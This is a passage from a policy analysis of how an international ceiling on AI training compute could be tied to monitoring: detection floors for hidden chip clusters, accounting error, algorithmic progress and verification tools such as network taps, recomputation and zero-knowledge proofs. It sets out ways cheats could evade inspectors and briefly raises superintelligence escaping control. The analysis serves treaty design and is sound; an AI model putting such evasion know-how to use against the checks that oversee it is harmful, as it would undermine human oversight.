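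Nobody seems to have measured k, and it probably isn't constant. If a legal model became able to do AI research by itself, a thief might need only enough chips to run it, and h could drop by orders of magnitude between one ceiling and the next. A schedule of equal steps would then be badly wrong at the most important step.

Plan A contains something close to this condition. In its scenario, governments resume scaling in January 2030, once they are confident they can prevent the theft of model weights. The AI Futures Project says they could have stayed paused if they weren't confident, and asks for research on whether anyone could tell early on. It also wants better ways to bound how much a rival could gain from distillation. So a finding about copying allows larger training, though it concerns security at declared sites rather than the search for hidden ones.

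Better security raises h without changing d. *Introducing Plan A* describes data centres where guards search people for USB drives and outgoing bandwidth is so low that copying the weights over the network would take decades. If these measures worked, a cheat would have to rely on distillation and copied methods, and the ceiling could rise even if monitors were no better at finding hidden clusters. An agreement that rewarded only better detection would not take this into account.

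Methods are harder to contain than weights, and Plan A lets them spread by making AI research public. In one scene, a company thinks it might be able to build a model that keeps learning on the job, and people around the world argue about whether to allow it. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that such a breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert projects. Plan A therefore gets most of its progress from more compute. The AI Futures Project explains in a reply to a reader that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects. Under that policy, k should be smaller, because the operators of a hidden cluster can copy less from a model that improved by using ten times as many chips than from one that improved through a published method, as long as nobody steals the weights.

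h also has a maximum value. Even if governments banned all new training, a cheater could start from models already free to download and methods already public. If a cluster too small to find would be dangerous given those models and methods, no ceiling satisfies the condition, though a low one would still stop legal developers from making the problem worse.

### Chips that escape the accounts

Cheats can also use declared chips, because inspectors never account for all of a site's work. Let N be the number of monitored chips, e the share whose work a determined cheat could conceal, and D the number of chips needed to produce something dangerous. The concealed chips must number no more than D, so

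N ≤ D / e

If 10,000 undetected chips are dangerous and 1% of all chips can escape the checks, the agreement can safely cover a million chips. Reducing the share that can escape to 0.1% raises that maximum to ten million, while the 6% that Dean and Larsen estimate lowers it to about 167,000. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If we ignore differences between the chips, the agreement could safely cover all of them only if less than 0.05% could escape.

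This condition limits how many chips can operate, while the ceiling limits the size of one run. The two limits are connected because large runs usually need many chips. At 40% utilisation, completing 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days takes about 290,000 H100s. With an error of 6%, a cheat could conceal the work of about 17,500 of them. Auditors would have to reduce the error to 3.4% to keep the number of concealed chips below 10,000.

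The relevant e is the share that a cheat could exploit, which may differ a lot from the average error. If staff mislabel 6% of jobs at random, the missed computing may be too scattered for anyone to combine into a training run. An error of 1% would be worse if a cheat could choose which jobs were mislabeled. Who might cheat also matters, because five rival companies are unlikely to pool their concealed chips, but a government could order them to. An agreement between governments should therefore count all the chips in a country together.

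A cheat could combine concealed work at declared sites with a hidden cluster just below the detection floor. D is then the same quantity as h(C), and the two conditions become one:

d + eN ≤ h(C)

Suppose 10,000 chips are enough to be dangerous, monitors can find hidden clusters as small as 1,000, and 1% of a million declared chips can escape the checks. Neither gap exceeds 10,000 chips on its own, but together they give a cheater about 11,000. Governments could fix this with better detection, better accounting or fewer chips. Certifying the smallest cluster that monitors can find wouldn't be enough to show whether the agreement was safe.

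The combined condition also weakens one of the main attractions of tying the ceiling to monitoring, which is that two governments needn't agree on how dangerous AI is. They can measure d and e in trials, but h is an estimate of danger. If their values for h differ tenfold, they will disagree about how good the monitors have to be, and testing the monitors against hidden chips won't settle the disagreement.

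### Absolute and relative danger

These conditions are based on absolute danger, where a sufficiently capable system is catastrophic regardless of what systems others have. A superintelligence that escapes human control would be dangerous in this way. Governments also worry about relative danger, which comes from one side gaining a lead over the other. A higher limit can reduce the relative danger from hidden clusters.

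In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, a reader suggested dismantling the compute supply chain by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on. A member of the Plan A team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would matter more. In their view, such a project wouldn't gain much strategic advantage under Plan A because legal projects would be far ahead, but during a long halt it could improve its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold while everyone else made no progress.

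A hidden stock of 100,000 chips is a plausible assumption. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Those chips may be spread across many places, and the Chinese government may know about them, but they did get past American export controls.

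Plan A applies the same argument to chips its inspectors miss. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments trace 98.5% of existing chips, and a rival that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. At that rate, an explosion that would take one year with all the world's chips would take about 26 years with 1.5% of them, or 10 to 44 years across the interval. Leaked algorithms would shorten these times.

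To put relative danger in the same form as the earlier conditions, assume that a hidden cluster is dangerous only if its yearly computation exceeds a share s of the largest legal run. With an H100's yearly output of about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, this gives

C ≥ 1.2 × 10^22 × d / s

This sets a minimum for the limit, so the limit has to be higher when detection is poor and can be lowered as detection improves. Better detection also supported a lower limit in the nuclear test ban talks, though for a different reason.

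Many governments will worry about both kinds of danger. The table below assumes that s is one-tenth. For copying, it also assumes, as in the opening example, that clusters of 1,000 chips are dangerous when the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, and clusters of 100 chips when it is 10^25. It leaves out concealed work at declared sites.

| Smallest hidden cluster that monitors can find | Lowest ceiling that keeps legal projects far enough ahead | Highest ceiling at which copying is tolerable |
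|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 H100s | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 10 H100s | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |

No limit satisfies both conditions in the first two rows, but any limit between 1.2 × 10^24 and 10^26 does in the third. Better detection therefore widens the range of acceptable limits in both directions but doesn't determine which one to choose. A government that wanted slow progress could then lower the limit without fearing a secret rival, and one that wanted better models could raise it.

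The reader who proposed dismantling the supply chain pointed out a weakness in the argument from relative danger. A world that keeps building legal chips and robots also gives a secret project more to seize. If the project built a smarter AI than anyone else had, it could use that AI to take a few per cent of the world's clusters out of reach, and could connect the AI to an existing robot economy and drone army. In a world without these, the project would have to build them first, and other countries would probably notice and bomb them. The reader also expected that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip industries would not attempt a secret project. Another participant doubted this, because each country would still gain power by going slightly further than its rivals.

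A large lead for legal projects over hidden ones is also reassuring only if the leading models are under control. If they might not be, raising the limit to stay ahead of a hidden cluster protects against a rival by letting legal projects build a more dangerous model.

### Adding a limit for safety

The missing term is how large a run would be acceptable if monitoring were perfect. Call this the safety limit, S. Let the monitoring limit, M, be the highest ceiling at which hidden and concealed chips together stay below the dangerous number. Then

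ceiling = the lower of S and M

If S is 10^26 FLOP and M is 10^25, better monitoring can justify raising the ceiling tenfold and no further. If S is 10^24, better monitoring can't justify a ceiling above 10^24. This resolves most of the conflict with people who want to base the limit on danger. MIRI and a supporter of the amended rule could still disagree about the value of S, but they would agree that a trial against hidden chips can't raise S.

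The original rule is also too strict in some cases, because it raises the ceiling only when monitoring improves. If M is already 10^26 and new evidence raises S from 10^24 to 10^25, the amended rule lets the ceiling rise to 10^25 with no improvement in monitoring. The original rule would delay runs that already pass both tests.

Plan A works roughly like the amended rule because, as Rodriguez and Cox note, it allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

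Relative danger is still a problem if the lowest ceiling that keeps legal projects ahead is higher than S. With the assumptions in the table and a safety limit of 10^24, monitors would have to find clusters as small as about eight H100s before a ceiling could both keep legal projects ahead and stay within the safety limit. Until then, governments would have to risk either a secret project getting ahead or an unsafe legal model. Someone who wants a very low ceiling therefore has at least as much reason to want better detection as someone who wants a high one.

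### When algorithms improve and monitors don't

Better algorithms let a smaller cluster do the same work, so h shrinks over time even if the ceiling never changes. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years

smallest dangerous cluster = h(C) / g^t

In a 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues estimated a threefold yearly rate, which MIRI suspects is now too low. At that rate, if k is 1 and the detection floor does not change, an agreement that started with a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have to lower the ceiling to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three. To keep the ceiling at 10^25 FLOP, monitors would have to be able to find clusters a third as large each year as the year before.

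This is a problem for the opening example, in which monitors took two years to earn a tenfold rise in the ceiling. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year, the ceiling could have risen by only about 11%, to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the ceiling should have fallen to 10^23 FLOP, even though the monitors had passed their trial. Both ceilings are too high, because better algorithms also make legal models more capable for the same training compute, and so more useful to copy.

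But hidden clusters may not benefit from all of this algorithmic progress. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that about 90% of it depends on scale. A method that helps only in very large runs does little for someone with a few hundred chips. The AI Futures Project wants research on how to encourage such methods, since they would mostly help legal projects. If that research succeeded, h would fall more slowly than the headline rate suggests.

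Better chips also make detection harder because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the same amount of computing will fit into smaller facilities. A detection method that relies on power use or cooling might find sites above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. If new chips did twice as much work per watt, the same method would still have a 10-megawatt threshold, but it would miss anything below 20,000 H100-equivalents.

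Koopmanschap and Barten also find that the search for hidden chips is the first method to stop working as the dangerous amount of computing shrinks. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones remain effective for longer. If tracking works, nobody can add new chips to a hidden cluster, and the old ones eventually wear out. The reader who wanted to dismantle the supply chain thought most GPUs fail after about five years. But if progress tripled what each chip could do every year, a chip that survived five years would do as much as 243 did at the start. Even if only a tenth survived, the cluster could do about 24 times as much as it did originally, so waiting for the chips to fail works only once almost all of them have.

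A certified detection floor needs an expiry date. Without one, the training limit would rest on a measurement that was correct when inspectors made it but no longer offers protection.

### Why a raised limit is hard to lower

The formulas suggest lowering the ceiling whenever monitoring falls behind, but this doesn't undo the earlier rise. A cheat can copy any model that already exists, so h depends on the highest ceiling developers have ever used, not just the current one. If governments raise the limit to 10^25 FLOP, let companies train at that scale and later return to 10^24, the larger models and the methods behind them will still exist. Governments could order companies to delete the weights, but they couldn't be sure of finding every stolen copy.

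The ceiling should therefore include a margin for progress that monitors may not match. If governments think detection might not improve for three years, they could set the ceiling so that the monitoring condition would still hold at the end of that period. With threefold progress a year and k equal to 1, they would divide the ceiling by 27, so a limit of 10^25 FLOP under today's monitoring would fall to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. It would be hard to persuade developers to accept this rule, especially those that had helped pay for the monitoring.

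Investment makes the limit even harder to lower. If a company builds data centres expecting larger training runs and governments then lower the limit again, the company, its lenders and its chip suppliers all lose money. Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, points to Nvidia's successful lobbying against American export controls on its chips. He expects far greater pressure against any plan that requires destroying chips and factories.

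Davidson's main objection to Plan A, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is that the accumulated chips would make AI progress faster and more dangerous if the agreement broke down. Plan A slows software progress from about 2030 but lets computing grow. By Davidson's reading of its figures, the world would have about 100 times as much computing by 2033, and 100 times more again by 2040. He uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that estimate, the explosion would be about 25 times faster than without the added computing if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040.

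These figures are sensitive to the factor of five. The AI Futures Project gives a range of 3.5 to 8 for a tenfold *cut*. With that range, a one-year explosion would shrink to between six days and a month in 2033, and to between two hours and two and a half days in 2040. The 2040 range shouldn't be taken literally, because it applies the same factor across a 10,000-fold increase in computing. But even a month would give two governments very little time to respond.

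Published algorithms that governments had banned as too dangerous add to the risk, because a defector could start using them all almost immediately. Many more companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to try.

The accounting condition, N ≤ D/e, leaves out this risk because it assumes that inspectors are still present. When an agreement collapses, every chip becomes unmonitored and e rises to 1. N therefore needs a separate limit, based on how likely a collapse is and how much damage those chips could then do. Certifying better monitors does little to reduce this risk, except to the extent that reliable monitoring makes governments less likely to abandon the agreement.

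How much the objection matters depends on what would happen without the agreement. Forethought concedes that if an uncontrolled race were already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster explosion could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10% and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, building up the chips could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

Plan A tries to deter defection by making the chips easy to destroy. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, and the United States would have the same power over them. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy that country's data centres.

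Davidson doubts that the other country would go through with the attack. It would expect to lose its own data centres in return, and the defector could copy its new model elsewhere first. China would also end up further behind, with a tenth of America's computing power instead of half, because both countries would keep some chips in storage and America would have far more of them. To stop the defector from rebuilding quickly, the other country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

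Even if both governments were willing, more chips would require faster detection. Monitors who take a week to notice forbidden work at a declared site might be good enough if an intelligence explosion would last a year. They would be nearly useless if it would last two weeks, because the defector could be halfway through before anyone responded. As the number of chips grows, the same monitors could be fast enough in 2030 but too slow in 2033.

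Davidson's alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. He isn't sure this is safer, but he would start there because it is easier to reverse. Governments can add chips later if software progress proves dangerous, but they would struggle to remove chips that companies already own. The AI Futures Project takes the idea seriously, and its list of scenarios it would like someone to work out includes a version of Plan A with tighter limits on computing.

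Freezing the number of chips also has drawbacks. More computing would let developers keep using large models that reason in readable text, while progress through software may push them towards models whose reasoning people can't read. Software also leaks to hidden projects more easily than chips do. Under the conditions above, adding chips makes the limit on N harder to keep, and improving software lowers h. An agreement that allows AI to advance has to accept at least one of these problems to some degree.

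Governments could raise a ceiling on FLOP tenfold while freezing the number of chips, because developers can run the same cluster for longer. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation completes a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month and one of 10^27 in ten months. If the agreement then collapsed, developers would have no more computing power than under the lower ceiling, but they would also have any model the longer run had produced.

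## What monitors can find and check in late 2026

Monitors can lower two terms in the condition d + eN ≤ h(C), the detection floor, d, and the share of declared work that a cheat could conceal, e. Nobody has certified a value for either. The public evidence suggests that d is roughly 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to hide a site, and possibly much more if a government does. Methods for lowering e advanced quickly in 2026, but most are still prototypes.

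### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, split the enforcement of a computing limit into three tasks. Monitors must stop known chips from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. They examine how each task changes as a violation requires less computing.

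Controlling known chips becomes more expensive but stays possible, because monitors check each chip individually. If they still have doubts about a site, they can have its power cut. Tracking new chips also stays possible because few companies can make them. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

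The difficulty of finding undeclared chips depends much more on the size of the site. A smaller site gives off fewer physical signs, employs fewer people who might talk, and resembles a larger number of ordinary buildings. If governments track every new chip, monitors need to search only once, when the agreement starts, but any cluster they miss then can still be used for training.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that most research money should go into the search, since it may be the hardest of the three tasks to make progress on. They also leave out consumer graphics cards, legal obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their confidence about known chips therefore assumes a good deal of cooperation.

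### What a data centre looks like from outside

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the best external sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. It can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are usually found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

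A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre container, with cooling units of a kind found in 43% of American commercial buildings.

The table below lists these signs, from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the time each cluster would need to complete a forbidden run at 40% utilisation.

| Hidden cluster | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
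|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 290 days | 80 years |

Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre uses about the same amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of about 75 MW each, so many of them use far more power than 10,000 H100s would.

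Worldwide, there are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW. Sites near that smaller size are hard to pick out in electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses each use as much power. Monitors can see those records only if the utility cooperates, which it may not do if the government hiding the site also controls the utility. Satellites can look for sites without permission, though aircraft need it.

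The 10 MW figure rests on very little data. It comes mainly from a program by Joshua Clymer that tries to pick out data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use the program to judge what satellites can detect, report that it found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four is a tiny sample, since a program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the point where detection starts to fail could be anywhere from about 3,200 to 10,000 H100s. Monitors would also need to know how often the program flags buildings by mistake. At one false alarm per thousand buildings, a search of a million would send inspectors to a thousand buildings for nothing.

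### Deliberate concealment and missing chips

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors can't rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range they call very uncertain, although a site at the top of it would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than researchers with public data can, but they don't publish their success rates.

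Chip records provide a separate check, because a hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are unaccounted for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced.

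Monitors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has matched about 15% of the chips to particular data centres, though it looked only for large ones. An agreement that required owners to declare their sites would quickly close much of this gap, at least for companies that wanted to obey it.

Sales records are weakest for the chips that monitors would most need them to find. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China, including through purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The Chinese government could declare these chips if it joined an agreement. If it didn't declare them, American sales records might contain no sign that they were in China.

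In Plan A's scenario, governments make a serious effort to find existing chips but miss 1.5% of them. The AI Futures Project's optimistic estimate is that they would miss 0.1%. Of today's 20.2 million chips, 1.5% would be about 300,000 and 0.1% about 20,000. These numbers are only illustrative, because they combine one group's chip count with percentages that another group chose for a future agreement.

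If all the missing chips were H100s in one cluster, 300,000 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in just over two hours, and 20,000 would take a day and a half. Over a year, the larger cluster would complete nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP and the smaller about 2.5 × 10^26. In practice, the chips might belong to many owners who didn't know about one another. A government that had planned ahead could gather them in one place, but it would then have to hide a large site.

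The same shares would amount to far more chips in a few years. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, and 0.1% of that is 200,000. In the branch with a secret project, the project has about 500,000.

None of these figures is a detection floor in the full sense, because nobody has attached a probability and a time to them.

### Making declared chips bad at training

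At declared sites, monitors know where the chips are and can put equipment next to them. One approach is to make the chips very slow at training but still able to answer questions.

Training a large model takes many racks of chips, which constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. Data centres have a fast network for this and another that carries prompts in and answers out. Monitors could require the owner to remove the training network and limit the speed of the other. They wouldn't have to see any of the company's code or data.

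Suppose each rack may send 10 megabytes per second, which is plenty for text. A full set of corrections for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte and would take about 28 hours to send. If a training step normally takes ten seconds, the limit would make ordinary training about 10,000 times slower.

The limit is less effective against training methods that exchange much less data. A rough extrapolation from published runs suggests such a method might be only about ten times slower under the limit, although nobody has publicly tried one on a frontier model over connections this slow. The limit would also inconvenience services that send or receive video. Removing cables and capping speeds require no scientific breakthrough, so the main uncertainty is how much protection they would give.

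Memory wipes would make the bandwidth limit more effective. The owner would regularly erase everything stored in a rack and prove it, for example by filling the memory with data that the monitor can check. The rack would then reload only approved models. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack can send out 864 gigabytes a day, slightly less than one full set of corrections for the trillion-parameter model. A daily wipe would therefore destroy much of the progress from illicit training before it could leave the rack.

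Wiping is still too slow for this. An early test by Amodo's engineers took about 24 hours for one rack and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, mostly in parts of the storage drives that the computer can't normally reach. A rack that took a day to wipe and then worked for a day would be idle half the time. Moving the drives out of the racks might cut the wipe to about 43 minutes, or 3% of a day. That delay is probably acceptable, but moving the drives would mean redesigning the racks and reloading models from a shared store.

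### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

Another approach is to check that the answers leaving a site came from an approved model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps on every wire that carries data between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes hashes, short fingerprints that no longer match if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later pick some of the fingerprints and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility for checking.

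*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which a facility with no outside connection repeats a random sample of the work to see whether an approved model gives the same answers.

This method is affordable because a small sample is enough. If auditors repeat a share f of the site's answers, the probability that they catch at least one of n false answers is

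1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose the owner sets aside computing power equal to 1% of the site's for checking, and repeating an answer takes ten times as much computing as producing it. Auditors can then repeat 0.1% of the answers. A cheat who sends 1,000 false answers has a 63% chance of being caught, and one who sends 3,000 has a 95% chance. A busy site can send millions of answers a day, so secret work that has to communicate with the outside would probably be caught after sending a very small fraction of that number.

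The owner's software also has to give exactly the same result every time. Normally it doesn't, because chips round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order. Some developers already use software that avoids this, with a reported loss of 5% or less.

Secrecy is harder, because the facility needs the model and the prompts to repeat the work, and its computers have to be ones the monitor trusts. The owner may fear that the model and prompts will leak. If physical isolation held any leak to 1,000 bits per second, a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 20-kilobyte description of a new training method would take less than three minutes. Isolation therefore protects weights much better than ideas, and governments might worry more about ideas.

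Monitoring with network taps also depends on the taps covering every connection and on nobody tampering with them, so inspectors would still have to examine the building. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists several unsolved engineering problems. One way to tap an optical fibre is to split its light, but it is unclear whether the weakened signal would need amplifying. Manufacturers would also have to show they could make enough secure taps for the very fast connections in modern data centres. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration that adds taps to an existing site used only for inference.

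Amodo says it is building a pilot that combines taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s, but it gives no results from the full system. According to the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source test version of such a tap, Amodo has graded the 17 pieces of engineering that the approach needs. It rated four as active, memory wipes as uncertain, and most of the others as not started or not on track. Even a successful pilot would cover one rack, while a site with 10,000 chips has hundreds of racks.

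### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof could remove much of the secrecy problem. The owner publishes a fingerprint of an approved model's weights. When the model answers a prompt, the owner can produce a mathematical proof that those weights generated the answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a system for producing them, which it tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that one H100 produced proofs at about 110 tokens per second. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, compared with about nine seconds for FlashProve.

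Producing a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model, but auditors could ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers. If a site spent an extra 1% of its GPU time on proofs, it could prove about one answer in 10,000, and a site that sent 30,000 false answers would have about a 95% chance of being caught. By this calculation, recomputation catches a cheating site after a tenth as many false answers using the same GPU time, but the site has to reveal much more.

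Checking a proof takes little computing power. A FlashProve proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. *Sable* (2026) describes another system, whose proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Sable specifies the model's calculation down to the last bit, including how the model chooses each token and when it stops. This precision matters because someone could use any freedom to vary an approved answer to send a hidden message.

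The software that creates the proofs also has to be correct. Errors in some earlier proof systems allowed people to prove false statements without anyone noticing. Anthropic's team used its own model, Claude, to help build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team also wrote computer-checked proofs of the main security guarantees. Anthropic calls the work intermediate progress.

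Even a perfect proof establishes only where an answer came from. A company could prove the origin of every answer it sent to customers and still be training a model on other chips in the same building. Monitors therefore also need a way to account for everything the chips do, such as tapping all the connections or measuring the chips' power use.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests one such measurement. A sensor outside the chip records the electric current the chip draws, and software compares this with a reference recording of permitted work. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training. A run lasting weeks would almost certainly be detected if misses were independent, but they may not be. If the reference recording is corrupt, the check can fail without warning and might miss every window. The owner's software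 also affects how much power a chip uses, so monitors shouldn't rely on the current alone.

### How much checking is enough

Better checks at declared sites eventually stop helping, because a cheat can use hidden chips instead. Suppose that a share u of the world's N chips is hidden, and that checks make illicit training on the others s times slower. If every declared site joined in the cheating, the total computing available for illicit training would equal that of

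N × (u + (1 − u) / s)

unrestricted chips. For today's 20.2 million chips, this gives the following totals:

| Slowdown at declared sites | Total if 0.1% of chips are hidden | Total if 1.5% are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2,040,000 | 2,290,000 |
| 100 times | 222,000 | 502,000 |
| 1,000 times | 40,000 | 323,000 |
| 10,000 times | 22,000 | 305,000 |

If 0.1% of chips are hidden, a 1,000-fold slowdown leaves the declared chips with about as much illicit capacity as the hidden ones, so even perfect checks would only halve the total. If 1.5% are hidden, the two are equal at a slowdown of about 66-fold, and increasing the slowdown from 100-fold to 10,000-fold would reduce the total by less than 40%. Once the checks reach these levels, engineers would do more good by helping to find hidden chips.

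The table shows a worst case, because it assumes the whole world cheats together and slowed chips can combine their work without further losses. A government that controlled a fifth of the declared chips would have only a fifth of the illicit capacity. But no public test has shown a 1,000-fold slowdown against someone determined to get around the checks. If bandwidth limits alone slow training only tenfold, the declared chips are still a much bigger problem than the hidden ones.

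For now, switching the chips off is the only check that clearly goes beyond 1,000-fold. Governments willing to accept a larger risk could leave chips running with inspectors, bandwidth limits and current sensors in place.

### Checking the size of a permitted run

Most of these methods are meant to show that no training is happening, but a ceiling tied to monitoring also needs a way to verify the training that does happen. FlashProve and Sable prove inference, so neither would measure the size of a training run. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include cryptographic proofs of training and three include rerunning declared work, but nobody has deployed either at frontier scale.

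Inspectors can already make a crude check. Even at peak speed, 10,000 H100s can perform only about 8.5 × 10^25 16-bit operations in 100 days. If the ceiling were 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could disconnect a cluster of that size from all other chips, let it run for 100 days and then switch it off. They wouldn't need to see the code, as long as they could prevent the developer from using 8-bit arithmetic, which would double the maximum.

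This would waste much of the allowance, because at 40% utilisation the developer would complete only about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of what the ceiling permits. Inspectors would still need to know where the run started and what happened to the model afterwards. But with this method, governments could permit some very large runs before anyone perfected training verification.

More precise checks would take a lot of storage and computing power. A developer could save copies of its partly trained model, and auditors could repeat the training between randomly chosen copies and the ones that follow them. With a trillion parameters, each copy might take up 10 to 20 terabytes, so hourly copies over 100 days would take up 24 to 48 petabytes. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10^24 FLOP, as much as MIRI would allow for an entire training run. This would take 1,000 H100s a month.

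Audits of a company's own logs avoid this expense, but Dean and Larsen expect an error of about 6%, which is too large for checking individual runs at a big company. Most of the technical methods still lack independent tests against skilled attackers, though the startup Lucid Computing has begun to run such tests.

### Ceilings that monitors could enforce today

Whether monitors can enforce a ceiling depends on how large a hidden cluster someone would need to break it. The table below assumes a one-year period and 40% utilisation. Its judgments apply Koopmanschap and Barten's findings to these cluster sizes.

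| Ceiling | H100s needed to break it in a year | If nobody hides the site | If a government hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | Monitors would probably miss it | Monitors would almost certainly miss it |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | Monitors would probably miss it | Monitors would almost certainly miss it |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | Monitors might find it | Monitors would probably miss it |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | Monitors would probably find it | Hard to hide, but monitors couldn't rule it out |

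So a ceiling of about 10^27 FLOP, the figure in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay, is the lowest of the four that monitors would have a good chance of enforcing against a determined government. They might be able to enforce 10^26 against companies, which have less power to hide a site and more employees who could report them. At 10^24 or 10^25, monitors could still hold declared sites to the limit by keeping chips switched off or isolated, but they couldn't rule out violations elsewhere.

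Even then, monitors could miss a hidden cluster of tens of thousands of H100s. A government could accept a ceiling of 10^27 if it thought such a cluster would be harmless even if its operators could copy legal models of that size. If it thought the cluster was already dangerous, no ceiling would satisfy the monitoring condition today, and the government would have to choose a low limit for other reasons, as MIRI does.

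Better chip records, rather than better satellites, may be the quickest way to change this. If governments could account for all but 0.1% of the world's 20.2 million chips, a hidden cluster could have at most about 20,000 chips, however well its owner concealed it. Even if all of them were H100s, they could complete only about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. To enforce a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP the same way, governments would have to account for all but about 800 chips.

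## How a gain in monitoring would be certified

The program behind the 10-megawatt estimate missed all four of the smaller data centres in its sample. That result is useful to researchers, but no government should let a rival train larger models on that evidence. Certification would require a claim that two hostile governments could both test and that is much more specific than "monitors can find clusters of 100 chips".

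### What a certificate would have to state

An invented example of a certified claim is that monitors find hidden clusters of 100 H100s at least 90% of the time, within six months of the chips' arrival. The claim would cover countries that hand over electricity records and admit inspectors to any building within two days, and clusters owned by a company acting without its government's help.

A six-month deadline is short enough for 100 H100s, which need more than nine months to reach 10^24 FLOP. To keep larger clusters under that limit, the certifier would have to set shorter deadlines, down to about three days for 10,000 chips. The deadline should be counted from when the chips arrive rather than when training begins, because three days is hardly enough time to get inspectors inside.

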